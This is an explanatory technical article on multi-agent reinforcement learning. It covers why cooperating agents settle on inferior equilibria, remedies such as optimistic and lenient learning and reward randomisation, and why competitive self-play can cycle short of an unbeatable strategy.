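# Local optima and emergent behaviour in multi-agent training, and failure against unfamiliar tactics

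## What are learned multi-agent policies, and what would make one optimal?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Researchers have used the method to build players of Go, chess, poker and StarCraft that beat strong humans, and to train simulated robots and cooperating teams. However, agents that train together, or against copies of themselves, often arrive at a way of playing that wins nearly every training game and then stop improving. Some of them later do badly against an opponent, or with a partner, whose play is unfamiliar. Whether their way of playing was ever optimal depends on the definition of optimal, which is less obvious with several learners than with one.

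### Games, rewards and policies

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard model, the stochastic game. At every step the game is in some state, each agent picks an action, and the actions together determine, perhaps with an element of chance, the next state and a reward for each agent. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent picking each available action, based on what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, sometimes combined with search. Each agent aims to maximize its expected total reward. Some games, such as chess, are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Others are common-reward, meaning all agents receive the same reward, and many games are neither.

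For any one agent, the other players, whether partners or opponents, are part of the environment, and they change as they learn. A good policy can therefore become a bad one without changing, and one can say how good a policy is only after specifying who else is playing. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that one can directly optimise expected reward only against a particular opponent or distribution of opponents.

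Many of these systems learn by some form of policy gradient. The agent plays a batch of games, choosing its actions with some randomness. For each action it took, the learning algorithm estimates whether the result was better or worse than usual from that situation, and then shifts the network's parameters slightly, so that the better-than-usual actions become more likely. Then the agent plays another batch. In symbols, agent $i$ with parameters $\theta_i$ and expected total reward $J_i$ moves in the direction

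$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i \propto \mathbb{E}\big[A_i(h,a)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big],$$

where $h$ is the history of the game, $h_i$ the part of it that the agent observed, $a$ the actions of all the agents, and $A_i$ the advantage, meaning how much better those actions do than average play from that point. The expectation runs over games that the current policies actually play, so an action that the agent never tries contributes nothing, and neither does a reply that no co-player ever makes.

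Self-play is training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe the usual process, in which the program starts by playing at random and gradually learns which actions do better against earlier versions of its strategy. Self-play needs no human games, and the opponent is always about the right strength for the learner. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, attributes much of the speed of self-play to this match in strength, because the learner meets easy problems first and hard ones later. However, the learner only meets opponents that its own training has produced.

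### Joining a network to a tree search

The best-known planners of this kind descend from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a board position and puts out two things: a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$, and a single number $v$ that estimates the final result. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly walks down the tree of possible continuations from the current position, adds a new position at the end of the walk, asks the network for its $v$, and passes that value back up to every move along the path. At each branching point the walk takes the move with the highest score. In the version that Plaat gives, the score is

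$$\frac{w_a}{n_a} + C\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a},$$

where $n_a$ counts the walks that have already gone through move $a$, $w_a$ is the sum of the values they brought back, $n$ is the total for the position, and $C$ sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, the second favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has so far neglected. The number of positions that a search examines before each move, its visits, is the usual measure of effort. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, ran 1,600 simulations per move in training and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

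The search is part of the training as well as of the play. After many walks, the shares of visits that the different moves received form a better policy than the network's first guess. Training then pulls the network towards the search. With $m$ for those shares and $z$ for the final result (+1, 0 or −1), the parameters $\theta$ move so as to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - m^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

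The first term rewards accurate forecasts of the result, the second rewards agreement with the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. A better network then improves the search, which in turn improves the network.

This search is very selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional champion program, and lost none of their 100 games. But the selection comes from the network, so a move with a tiny $p_a$ gets few visits, and the same network is used to model both players during the look-ahead. Search corrects many of the network's errors, but it is least reliable where the network both overlooks a reply and misjudges the resulting position.

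### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Write $u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ for the expected reward of player $i$ when it uses policy $\pi_i$ and everyone else uses $\pi_{-i}$. A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against a given fixed set of co-players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

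Once the others stand still, the game is an ordinary single-agent problem, and a best response is what perfect training would find. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$ in which everybody is best-responding at once, so that no single player gains by changing its own:

$$u_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \pi_i .$$

With hidden information or simultaneous moves, optimal play often has to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Games such as chess and Go, in which nothing is hidden, always have an optimal policy without randomness.

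In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy comes with a strong guarantee, and the argument for it is short. At equilibrium the opponent's policy is a best response, so it maximises the opponent's reward. Since the opponent's reward is the player's loss, it is also the policy that hurts the player most. Any other opponent does the same damage or less. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, derives the consequence from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which states that

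$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

This common number is the value of the game. An equilibrium policy guarantees at least this value on average against any opponent, so a player who alternates seats and uses an equilibrium policy in each cannot lose on average. The player needs no knowledge of the opponent, but may not win much, because an equilibrium policy does not necessarily exploit a weak opponent's mistakes.

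Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee: it is what a best-responding opponent gains against the policy beyond the value of the game. For a pair of policies, Rudolph and colleagues average what a best-responding opponent earns in each of the two seats,

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\sigma}u_1(\sigma,\pi_2)+\max_{\tau}u_2(\tau,\pi_1)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ runs over every policy open to player 1 and $\tau$ over every policy open to player 2. The result is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the definition to $n$ players as the average amount that a player could gain by deviating alone. An average can hide one large gain among many small ones, so an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that no player can gain more than $n\varepsilon$.

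Computing exploitability exactly requires the true best response, which is infeasible to find in large games, so researchers estimate it in various ways. Even an exact figure measures only how bad the worst case is. In Schmid's example, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

### Where the guarantee lapses

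The safety argument relies on any gain for the opponent being an equal loss for the player. But with a third player, or when the players' interests overlap, a co-player can move away from equilibrium and greatly harm someone else while losing little itself.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which three players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Every arrangement with equal spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and plays its own part in it, the three will probably not end up equally spaced. When Facebook AI announced the poker program that Brown and Sandholm describe, it concluded that in games with more than two players, a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy. Players can also do worse when others collude against them. In the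 version of the game in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012), the players divide 24 points a day, so an equal share is 8, but two players who coordinate can hold the third to 6 and share the other 18.

Shared interests do not restore the guarantee. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses a small game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays both agents 5 whatever they do next, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents then choose $a$ or $b$, and each receives 10 if they match or −10 if they differ. Matching on $a$ and matching on $b$ are both equilibria, and both give the highest payoff in the game. But an agent that learned to play $a$ and an agent that learned to play $b$ can score −10 together, even though each one's policy is part of an optimal equilibrium.

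Policies can still be strong in games where the theorem does not apply. Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although its algorithm is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in that game and playing an equilibrium would not have guaranteed a win anyway. In such games, the case for a policy has to rest on its results against specific opponents.

### Three things called a local optimum

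Researchers use "local optimum" for at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

Learning can stall, even at a very bad policy, because the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero or close to zero. A common design passes the network's raw scores through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. In a one-move game, the gradient for the score of action $a$ is then $\pi(a)\,[q(a)-\bar q]$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$, $q(a)$ is what the action earns and $\bar q$ is the policy's average. Suppose an agent always plays rock against an opponent that always plays paper. It loses every game, but its gradient is zero for rock because $q(a)$ equals the average, and zero for paper and scissors because $\pi(a)$ is zero. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play in Markov Potential Games* (2022) notes that the gradient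 vanishes for every policy without randomness, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In practice, a softmax can only approach certainty, so learning becomes extremely slow but does not quite stop. The problem is partly due to the softmax design. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the points where the gradient gives no further improvement are exactly the Nash equilibria.

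An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, because another equilibrium may be better for everyone. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) give the Stag Hunt as an example in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*. Two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, while either can catch a rabbit without help. Both hunting rabbits is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, so its exploitability is zero. The game of Peshkin and colleagues also has an equilibrium that is worse for both agents. Suppose the second agent has not settled on an action for the risky branch and plays $a$ with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The first agent can then expect at most 5 there, so it stays on the safe branch. While it does, the second agent's choice affects neither agent's reward, so the second agent has no incentive to settle. Both receive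 5 when 10 was available, and to escape they would have to change together.

The third situation is a best response to the training opponents that other opponents can beat. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, against a fixed opponent that plays scissors 80% of the time and paper 20%. Rock scores $0.8-0.2=0.6$ per game on average, scissors 0.2 and paper −0.8. A learner that starts with equal probabilities shifts towards rock. It also shifts towards scissors until its average score passes 0.2, when scissors becomes worse than average. It ends up always playing rock, which scores 0.6, the maximum for any policy against this opponent. But an opponent that switches to paper wins every game. Since the value of the game is 0, the exploitability of always playing rock is 1, the highest possible.

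| Policy | Earned per game against the training opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rock two thirds of the time, paper and scissors one sixth each | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 |

Between the first and last rows, each 0.1 increase in safety lowers reward by 0.06. Training against a fixed opponent always favours reward over safety, because no training game penalises the risk.

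Always playing rock is the global optimum of the objective that training actually had, not merely a local one, so more exploration or a larger network would only find it faster. Different opponents would change the outcome, but if the opponent learns too, the pair may cycle through rock, paper and scissors without settling. The term "local optimum" is best kept for a policy that training cannot improve by small changes although a better one exists. This definition includes the stalled gradient and the rabbit hunters but excludes the rock player.

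### Emergent behaviour

Much of what such agents do is emergent, but definitions of the term vary in breadth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) limits its discussion to what a collective does and none of its members does alone, excluding new behaviour of single agents in multi-agent settings, such as tool use. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) discusses a philosophical definition under which an emergent property can be neither predicted from the parts nor reduced to them. That test is demanding, and much learned behaviour can be explained fairly well after the fact. For trained agents, a more practical definition is behaviour that nobody specified and that the reward function does not directly reward.

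AlphaZero's chess openings fit this definition. The program received only the rules of chess and the result at the end of each game. During self-play, it still found and frequently played each of the twelve openings most common among human players. These openings were good, but a habit that loses to the first unfamiliar opponent would also fit the definition if nobody asked for it.

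## Why do agents with a shared goal settle on an inferior solution?

The rabbit hunters in the Stag Hunt are stuck because neither gains by switching alone. Agents usually get stuck this way because each judges its actions by their average result with a partner that is still exploring. An action that works only if the partner does its share has a poor average early in training, so both agents drop it before either has learned to do its share. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, a term from work in the early 2000s on evolving cooperative programs.

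### How an average misleads

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. Two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same reward: 3 if both choose A, −6 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses A with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$E[A]=3p-6(1-p)=9p-6,\qquad E[B]=E[C]=-6p.$$

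A is the better choice only if $9p-6>-6p$, which means the partner must choose A with probability $p>2/5$. When both agents explore uniformly, $p$ is only 1/3, so A earns each of them −3 on average while B and C earn −2. Both agents therefore choose A a little less often, which makes it a worse choice for the other. The gap between A and the alternatives, $15p-6$, goes from −1 at the start to −3 when $p$ has fallen to 1/5, and to −6 when the partner never chooses A.

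Action C is an exact duplicate of B, but without it the agents would learn to cooperate, because uniform explorers would choose A half the time, which is above the threshold. So the risk of settling on the inferior solution depends on the number of ways to fail as well as the size of the penalty. In a realistic task, most of what an untrained partner might do is useless for the best joint plan.

### The Climb Game

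The standard test for this problem is the Climb Game, which dates from 1998. Again both players receive the same reward:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how learners behave when they judge actions by their average payoff. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, player 1 earns about −6.3 with A, −5.7 with B and 1.7 with C. For player 2 the averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both move to C, where they earn 5. Player 1 can then get 6 by switching to B, after which player 2 can get 7 by switching to B too. They stay there because if one player alone switches to A, the payoff falls by 37, and switching alone to C gains nothing. If the partner mixes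 only A and B, A becomes the better choice only when the partner plays it more than 37/78 of the time, or about 47%, so neither player has a reason to start playing A.

The formal name for the position of (A, A) is a shadowed equilibrium. Palmer and colleagues define it by what happens when one agent deviates. A joint policy $\bar\pi$ is in the shadow of another, $\hat\pi$, if some agent $i$ has a deviation $\pi_i$ from $\bar\pi$ that yields less than the worst single deviation from $\hat\pi$:

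$$u(\pi_i,\bar\pi_{-i})<\min_{j,\,\pi_j}u(\pi_j,\hat\pi_{-j}).$$

In the Climb Game, a deviation from (A, A) can yield −30, while the worst deviation from (C, C) yields 0. So (C, C) shadows (A, A), even though (C, C) is not itself an equilibrium. The definition of shadowing compares worst cases, but the learners respond to averages. In the three-action game, the worst deviation from either (A, A) or (B, B) yields −6. Because the value for (A, A) is not strictly lower, (B, B) does not shadow it, yet the agents still abandon A.

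### Policy gradients inherit the problem

The early work mostly concerned Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Policy gradients adjust action probabilities directly but rely on the same averages. In *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018) derived the gradient for cooperating agents and showed that it weights each of an agent's actions by the joint value averaged over the partners' current policies. Their example is a reward landscape with a wide hill that peaks at a reward of 0 and a narrow hill that peaks at 10. An action aimed at the narrow hill earns a high reward only if the partner also aims precisely, so its average value is lower.

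Wei and colleagues found that training with a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the whole team's joint action, is not enough to avoid this. MADDPG, a leading method at the time, had such a critic but evaluated each agent's action alongside partner actions from stored past games, so it also averaged over partners who had not yet learned. Their own method had each agent learn a distribution over joint actions that started out very random and quickly became less so, and it reached better solutions than MADDPG.

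A construction with only two actions isolates the cause. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, two agents each choose $a$ or $b$. Both choosing $a$ pays 2, both choosing $b$ pays 1, and a mismatch pays 0. If the agents choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward and its gradient are

$$J=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq,\qquad \nabla J=(3q-1,\;3p-1).$$

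When $p$ and $q$ are both below 1/3, both components of the gradient are negative, so gradient ascent lowers both probabilities to 0, where the reward is 1 instead of 2. If the agents then raised $p$ and $q$ together, keeping them equal, their reward would fall from 1 to 2/3 before rising, and would not return to 1 until $p=2/3$.

The barrier exists only because the agents randomise separately. A single controller choosing the joint action would maximise $2x_{aa}+x_{bb}$, where $x_{aa}$ and $x_{bb}$ are the probabilities of the two matching pairs. This function is linear, so it has no inferior local optimum. The controller can move probability directly from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$, which raises the reward from the first step, whereas separate agents making the same shift will sometimes choose mismatched actions along the way.

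Zhang and colleagues prove that adding a large enough bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the reward removes such traps. The bonus has to outweigh the curvature of the original objective, and in this game a weight just above 0.75 is enough. The agents then optimise reward plus bonus, so at the only optimum both choose $a$ about 91% of the time, for an expected reward of about 1.66. Gradually withdrawing the bonus would take them to the full 2.

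But the same treatment fails in the three-action game. A strong bonus keeps the agents near uniform play, where A is the worse choice, so at the single optimum they choose A less than a third of the time. Gradually removing the bonus then leads them to stop choosing A completely. Extra randomness helps only if the better solution also scores higher on average against a random partner.

### When the gradient is right but the sample is wrong

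Agents can also settle on an inferior solution when average rewards favour the best one, because they estimate those averages from a limited number of games. Corrado and Hanna (2025) were the first to show this for agents that follow separate policy gradients, in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*. In their example, both agents get 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner who picks at random, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so the expected gradient points to A. But suppose one agent happens to play A, B, A, B over four games while the other plays B, A, B, A. In this sample A always earns 0 and B always earns 6, so both agents shift towards B.

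Each agent tried each action exactly twice, so neither agent's record looks unbalanced. The error is in the combinations, because (A, A) and (B, B) never came up. One unlucky batch does limited damage, since A remains the better choice on average as long as the partner plays it more than a quarter of the time. But if a run of such batches pushes both agents' probability of playing A below a quarter, even the expected gradient favours B.

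More data would reduce the error, but Corrado and Hanna propose a remedy that needs fewer samples. During training, a central program chooses the joint actions and favours combinations that have come up too rarely, while each agent still learns its own policy. With the policies held fixed, this matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 30–50% fewer samples. In training, it raised the share of successful episodes by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a task where two agents push a boulder, and 10 in a foraging task. Correcting each agent's sample separately did not help in the boulder task and lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world. Two agents that each balance only their own actions can alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) forever, without ever trying (A, A) or (B, B).

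These gains do not show that coordinated sampling fixes relative overgeneralisation. In most of the original games, the expected gradient initially pointed the wrong way, so Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards to correct this and study sampling error alone. With the original rewards, more accurate sampling would only give a better estimate of a gradient that points the wrong way. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, which limits a central sampler to small teams.

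### Optimistic and lenient learners

The oldest remedies replace the average with a more optimistic estimate. If an action once gave a reward of 11, it can do so again when the partner cooperates, and its bad results may be due to the partner's actions. Distributed Q-learning, from 2000, is an extreme version that only ever revises its estimates upwards. When the Climb Game's rewards involve no chance, such a learner finds that the highest possible reward is 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so it chooses A.

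The method fails when rewards are random. Palmer and colleagues describe a version of the Climb Game in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a learner that remembers the best result values B at 14 and prefers it to A. It cannot tell whether a bad result came from its partner's choice, which training could fix, or from chance.

Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, is a compromise. It moves an estimate up at rate $\alpha$ after a better result than expected, and down at a smaller rate $\beta$ after a worse one. The Climb Game shows how hard the compromise is. Write $r=\beta/\alpha$. While partners choose uniformly, both players rank A first only if $r$ is below 1/7. In the noisy version, an agent whose partner plays B has an estimate for B that settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

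$$14-Q=rQ\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=\frac{14}{1+r}.$$

This is above 11 whenever $r<3/11$. So any setting optimistic enough to make the agents choose A in the plain game will also make them value the noisy (B, B) above the reliable 11.

Lenient learning varies the optimism over time. The agent ignores a disappointing result with probability $1-e^{-KT}$, where $K$ is a constant and $T$ is a temperature that falls each time the agent meets the same situation and action. It therefore ignores almost all disappointing results early on and later becomes an ordinary averaging learner. The timing of this change is hard to get right. Palmer and colleagues tested hysteretic and lenient learners in a grid-world version of the Climb Game, where two firefighters have to coordinate to put out a fire. Both methods mostly found the better solutions when the agents could see each other make the crucial choice,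 but settled on worse ones when they could not. Lenient learners that stayed lenient were misled by random rewards, and those that returned to averaging fell back into relative overgeneralisation.

Their own algorithm instead estimates, for each type of behaviour, the range of total rewards that occur without a coordination failure, drops episodes outside that range, and averages the rest. With the −30s gone, the averages favour A, and the 14s and 0s still average to 7. The method consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts, with and without random rewards. However, it requires coordination failures to produce rewards that stand out from ordinary bad luck.

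*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later brought optimism to policy gradients. It changed one line of MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, so that every negative advantage is treated as zero. Training still makes an action more likely after a better result than expected, but no longer directly makes it less likely after a worse one. Over 25 rounds of the Climb Game, the modified agents scored 275 (11 a round) and ordinary MAPPO scored 175 (7 a round). In a similar game with penalties between 25 and 100 for failing to coordinate, the scores were 250 and 50. Two general-purpose exploration methods did no better than ordinary MAPPO in the Climb Game or in the second game at these penalties. They encourage agents to try more actions, but do not change how agents judge a good action that scored badly because of a partner's choice.

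The change also helped in larger tasks, where Zhao and colleagues report better results than strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and equal results on the other six. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with a competing method left all deliveries to one of the pair, while the optimistic agents learned to circulate and deliver faster. Because they discard negative results, the optimistic agents learned more slowly at first in the simulated robotics tasks. Optimistic Q-learning with neural networks did badly in Overcooked, where the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst play. The policy-gradient version avoids this overestimation, but Zhao and colleagues expect it to fail too when random rewards are misleading, a case they did not test.

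In Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, also from 2024, each agent learns the range of situations that could follow its action, samples several, and updates its estimate from the most valuable one. The algorithm often beat earlier decentralised methods, but it assumes that the environment is deterministic and that all the variation comes from the agent's partners.

More recent work gives optimism a mathematical basis. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the plain average with an exponential one. An agent ranks its actions by

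$$\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Q}\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the partners' actions and $\beta$ now stands for the appetite for risk. Near zero, the ranking is the ordinary one by averages. As $\beta$ grows, the best outcomes count for more and more. In the three-action game with uniform partners, A overtakes B once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.16, so a moderate appetite for risk is enough.

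In a small grid world with exact calculations, agents using the ordinary version spent most of their time at the safe, inferior location, while those using the risk-seeking version spent most of theirs at the best one. The evidence from learning by trial and error is weaker. In a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the best risk-seeking setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are small given standard deviations between 1.6 and 4.1. The decentralised version also assumes deterministic transitions, so it does not solve the old problem with noise.

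### Trying a joint change for several steps

Some improvements require the agents to change together and keep up the change for more than one step. An ordinary policy gradient misses these, as DeWeese and Qu (2026) explain in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*. Suppose a policy never takes some action, and training raises the action's probability to a tiny $\varepsilon$. Taking the action once has a probability of about $\varepsilon$, but taking it at two particular steps has a probability of $\varepsilon^2$, which drops out of the derivative. The gradient therefore measures the effect of trying the action once and then returning to the old policy.

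In one example, two agents each hold the number 0 or 1 and can see only their own. At every step, both choose their next number. The pair earns 3 for matching on 0 and 10 for matching on 1, and loses 5 for each agent that changes its number. A pair that always chooses 0 is stuck. If both agents switch to 1 for one step, the pair earns nothing on that step and loses 7 when they switch back, whereas staying at 0 would have earned 3 each time. With later rewards discounted by 10% a step, the pair ends up 12 worse off than if it had stayed at 0. Switching for two steps leaves it 4.8 worse off, and switching for three leaves it 1.7 better off.

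The remedy is to train with excursions of $k$ steps. The algorithm draws a deterministic joint policy, which covers every agent, and has the agents follow it for $k$ steps before drawing again. The agents therefore switch together and keep to the new policy long enough to benefit. Training adjusts the probability of drawing each joint policy. After training, each agent can carry out its part of a single drawn policy on its own. In the number game, $k=3$ is enough to escape from a policy worth 24.2 towards one worth 95.8. In a second game, two agents in separate corridors have to leave a nearby pair of buttons that gives a reward of 5 for a distant pair that gives 18, and escape requires $k=7$.

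DeWeese and Qu also prove that, wherever training stops, the expected shortfall from the best deterministic policy is at most

$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.9 in both games) and $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step. The bound shrinks exponentially with $k$ but is loose. In the number game it would not exclude the bad solution until $k=23$. The main cost is the number of joint policies, which is 16 in the number game and already 576 in the button game. The experiments so far are all of this size, so it is unclear whether the method is practical for large neural networks.

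### Changing the rewards instead

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm alone and alters the game. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied a harsher Stag Hunt, in which the hunters have separate rewards but both do best at the same equilibrium. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt the hare. If only one hunts the hare, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets a penalty $c$. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if the partner does so with probability above

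$$\frac{1-c}{2-c}.$$

This threshold is 6/7 with $c=-5$ and about 99% with $c=-100$. If both hunters start below it, both learn to hunt the hare. When the starting probabilities are uniformly random, policy gradient therefore learns to hunt the stag in at most 27% of runs with $c=-5$ and 2% with $c=-100$. In experiments with ten runs per setting, a standard policy gradient method rarely found the stag solution, and found it less often as the penalty increased.

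Reward randomisation draws $N$ random payoff tables, trains a pair of agents on each, and scores all the pairs in the original game. In a quarter of such tables, hunting the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so a pair trained there easily learns to do it. Tang and colleagues put the probability that at least one pair finds the stag equilibrium at no less than $1-0.6^N$, which is over 90% with five tables and over 99% with ten, however large the penalty in the original game. Restarting ordinary training from new random policies would take more attempts as the penalty grew.

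Reward randomisation also worked in longer games. In one, two agents on a five-by-five grid can eat apples for 2 points each or catch a monster together for 5 each, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. Even with advanced exploration techniques, ordinary policy gradient did not discover the risky cooperation in this game, another grid game or the online game Agar.io, while reward randomisation found it in all three.

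The method requires many training runs and a reward that depends on a few known events with adjustable weights. If the reward could be any function of the situation, there would be too many possible rewards to sample. The best pair may also have habits that helped only under its altered rewards, so Tang and colleagues usually train it further on the original ones. In the Stag Hunt this further training is safe, because when both hunters reliably go for the stag, either one would get less by switching to the hare.

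## Why can competitive self-play stop short of an unbeatable strategy?

Every two-player zero-sum game has a policy that cannot lose on average when the players alternate seats. Self-play can miss it, even if each new version of the agent beats the last. Schmid proves that if each player keeps switching to a best response to the other's latest policy, and the policies eventually stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the other. But in training, the policies may never stop changing, and a learned policy may be only the best one the algorithm found, not a true best response.

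### Rock-paper-scissors-water

Schmid illustrates endless change by adding a fourth move, water, to rock-paper-scissors. Water draws against everything. The player who chooses the row receives:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always playing water is optimal, because it never loses and the value of the game is 0. But suppose the agent starts with rock. The best response is paper, which earns 1, while water would earn 0. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so the cycle repeats. Each policy in the cycle beats the one before and has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game.

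More training does not help, because no opponent ever makes water strictly the best move. Against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and water otherwise, the three ordinary moves earn

$$\text{rock: } s-p,\qquad \text{paper: } r-s,\qquad \text{scissors: } p-r.$$

These add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, which is at least as good as water. Water ties for best only if $r=p=s$. Even an agent that already plays water has no incentive to keep playing it, since all four moves earn 0 against a copy that plays water. It can drift to rock without earning less, and the next version can then start the cycle by playing paper.

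Smaller steps do not solve the problem either. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics* (2019) proves that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, play that moves towards the best response in discrete steps ends in a repeating cycle from any starting point. Schmid notes that self-play can also fail when agents improve by only a few policy-gradient steps at a time.

Self-play can stop short of an unbeatable strategy because each new version responds only to the one before it. *InnateCoder* (2025) contrasts this with fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each new policy is a best response to a mixture of all the earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy then converges to an equilibrium, although this can take very many steps.

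Averaging the policies from ordinary self-play does not guarantee an unbeatable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors the average happens to be optimal, with each move played one third of the time, but Schmid gives a two-move game in which it is not. The row player gets 1 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and −2 if they differ. Both should play A two thirds of the time, but successive best responses average out to playing each move half the time. A row player who does the same loses half a point per game on average to an opponent who always plays A.

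### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most games mix such cycles with differences in skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the two can always be separated. A symmetric game gives both players the same options, as chess does if each match consists of one game with each colour. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the expected result of agent $v$ against agent $w$, and rate each agent by its average result $f$ against all agents. Then

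$$\phi(v,w)=\big[f(v)-f(w)\big]+c(v,w).$$

The bracket is the transitive part, in which the agent with the higher rating always wins. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part. It averages zero over all opponents for every agent, so any advantage against some opponents comes with a disadvantage against others. In rock-paper-scissors-water, all four moves have a rating of 0, so the whole game is cyclic.

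If a game has only the transitive part, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all earlier ones, and self-play makes steady progress. The opposite extreme is the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues. Each agent is a point in a disc, and $v$ scores $v_1w_2-v_2w_1$ against $w$. The agent at the centre draws with everyone. Any other agent loses to some opponent, and its worst loss is proportional to its distance from the centre. When an agent trains against a copy of itself, the gradient is $(v_2,-v_1)$, which is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the agent. Each step therefore moves the agent around the disc and slightly outward. The agent beats its previous version at each step but also becomes more exploitable, until it reaches the edge.

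Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and try to win more areas than the other. The final self-play agent did worse than the agents from three methods that train a population. But when the researchers counted every agent that self-play had produced during training, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three, because it had found useful strategies and then dropped them. In a second game, self-play came last by both measures.

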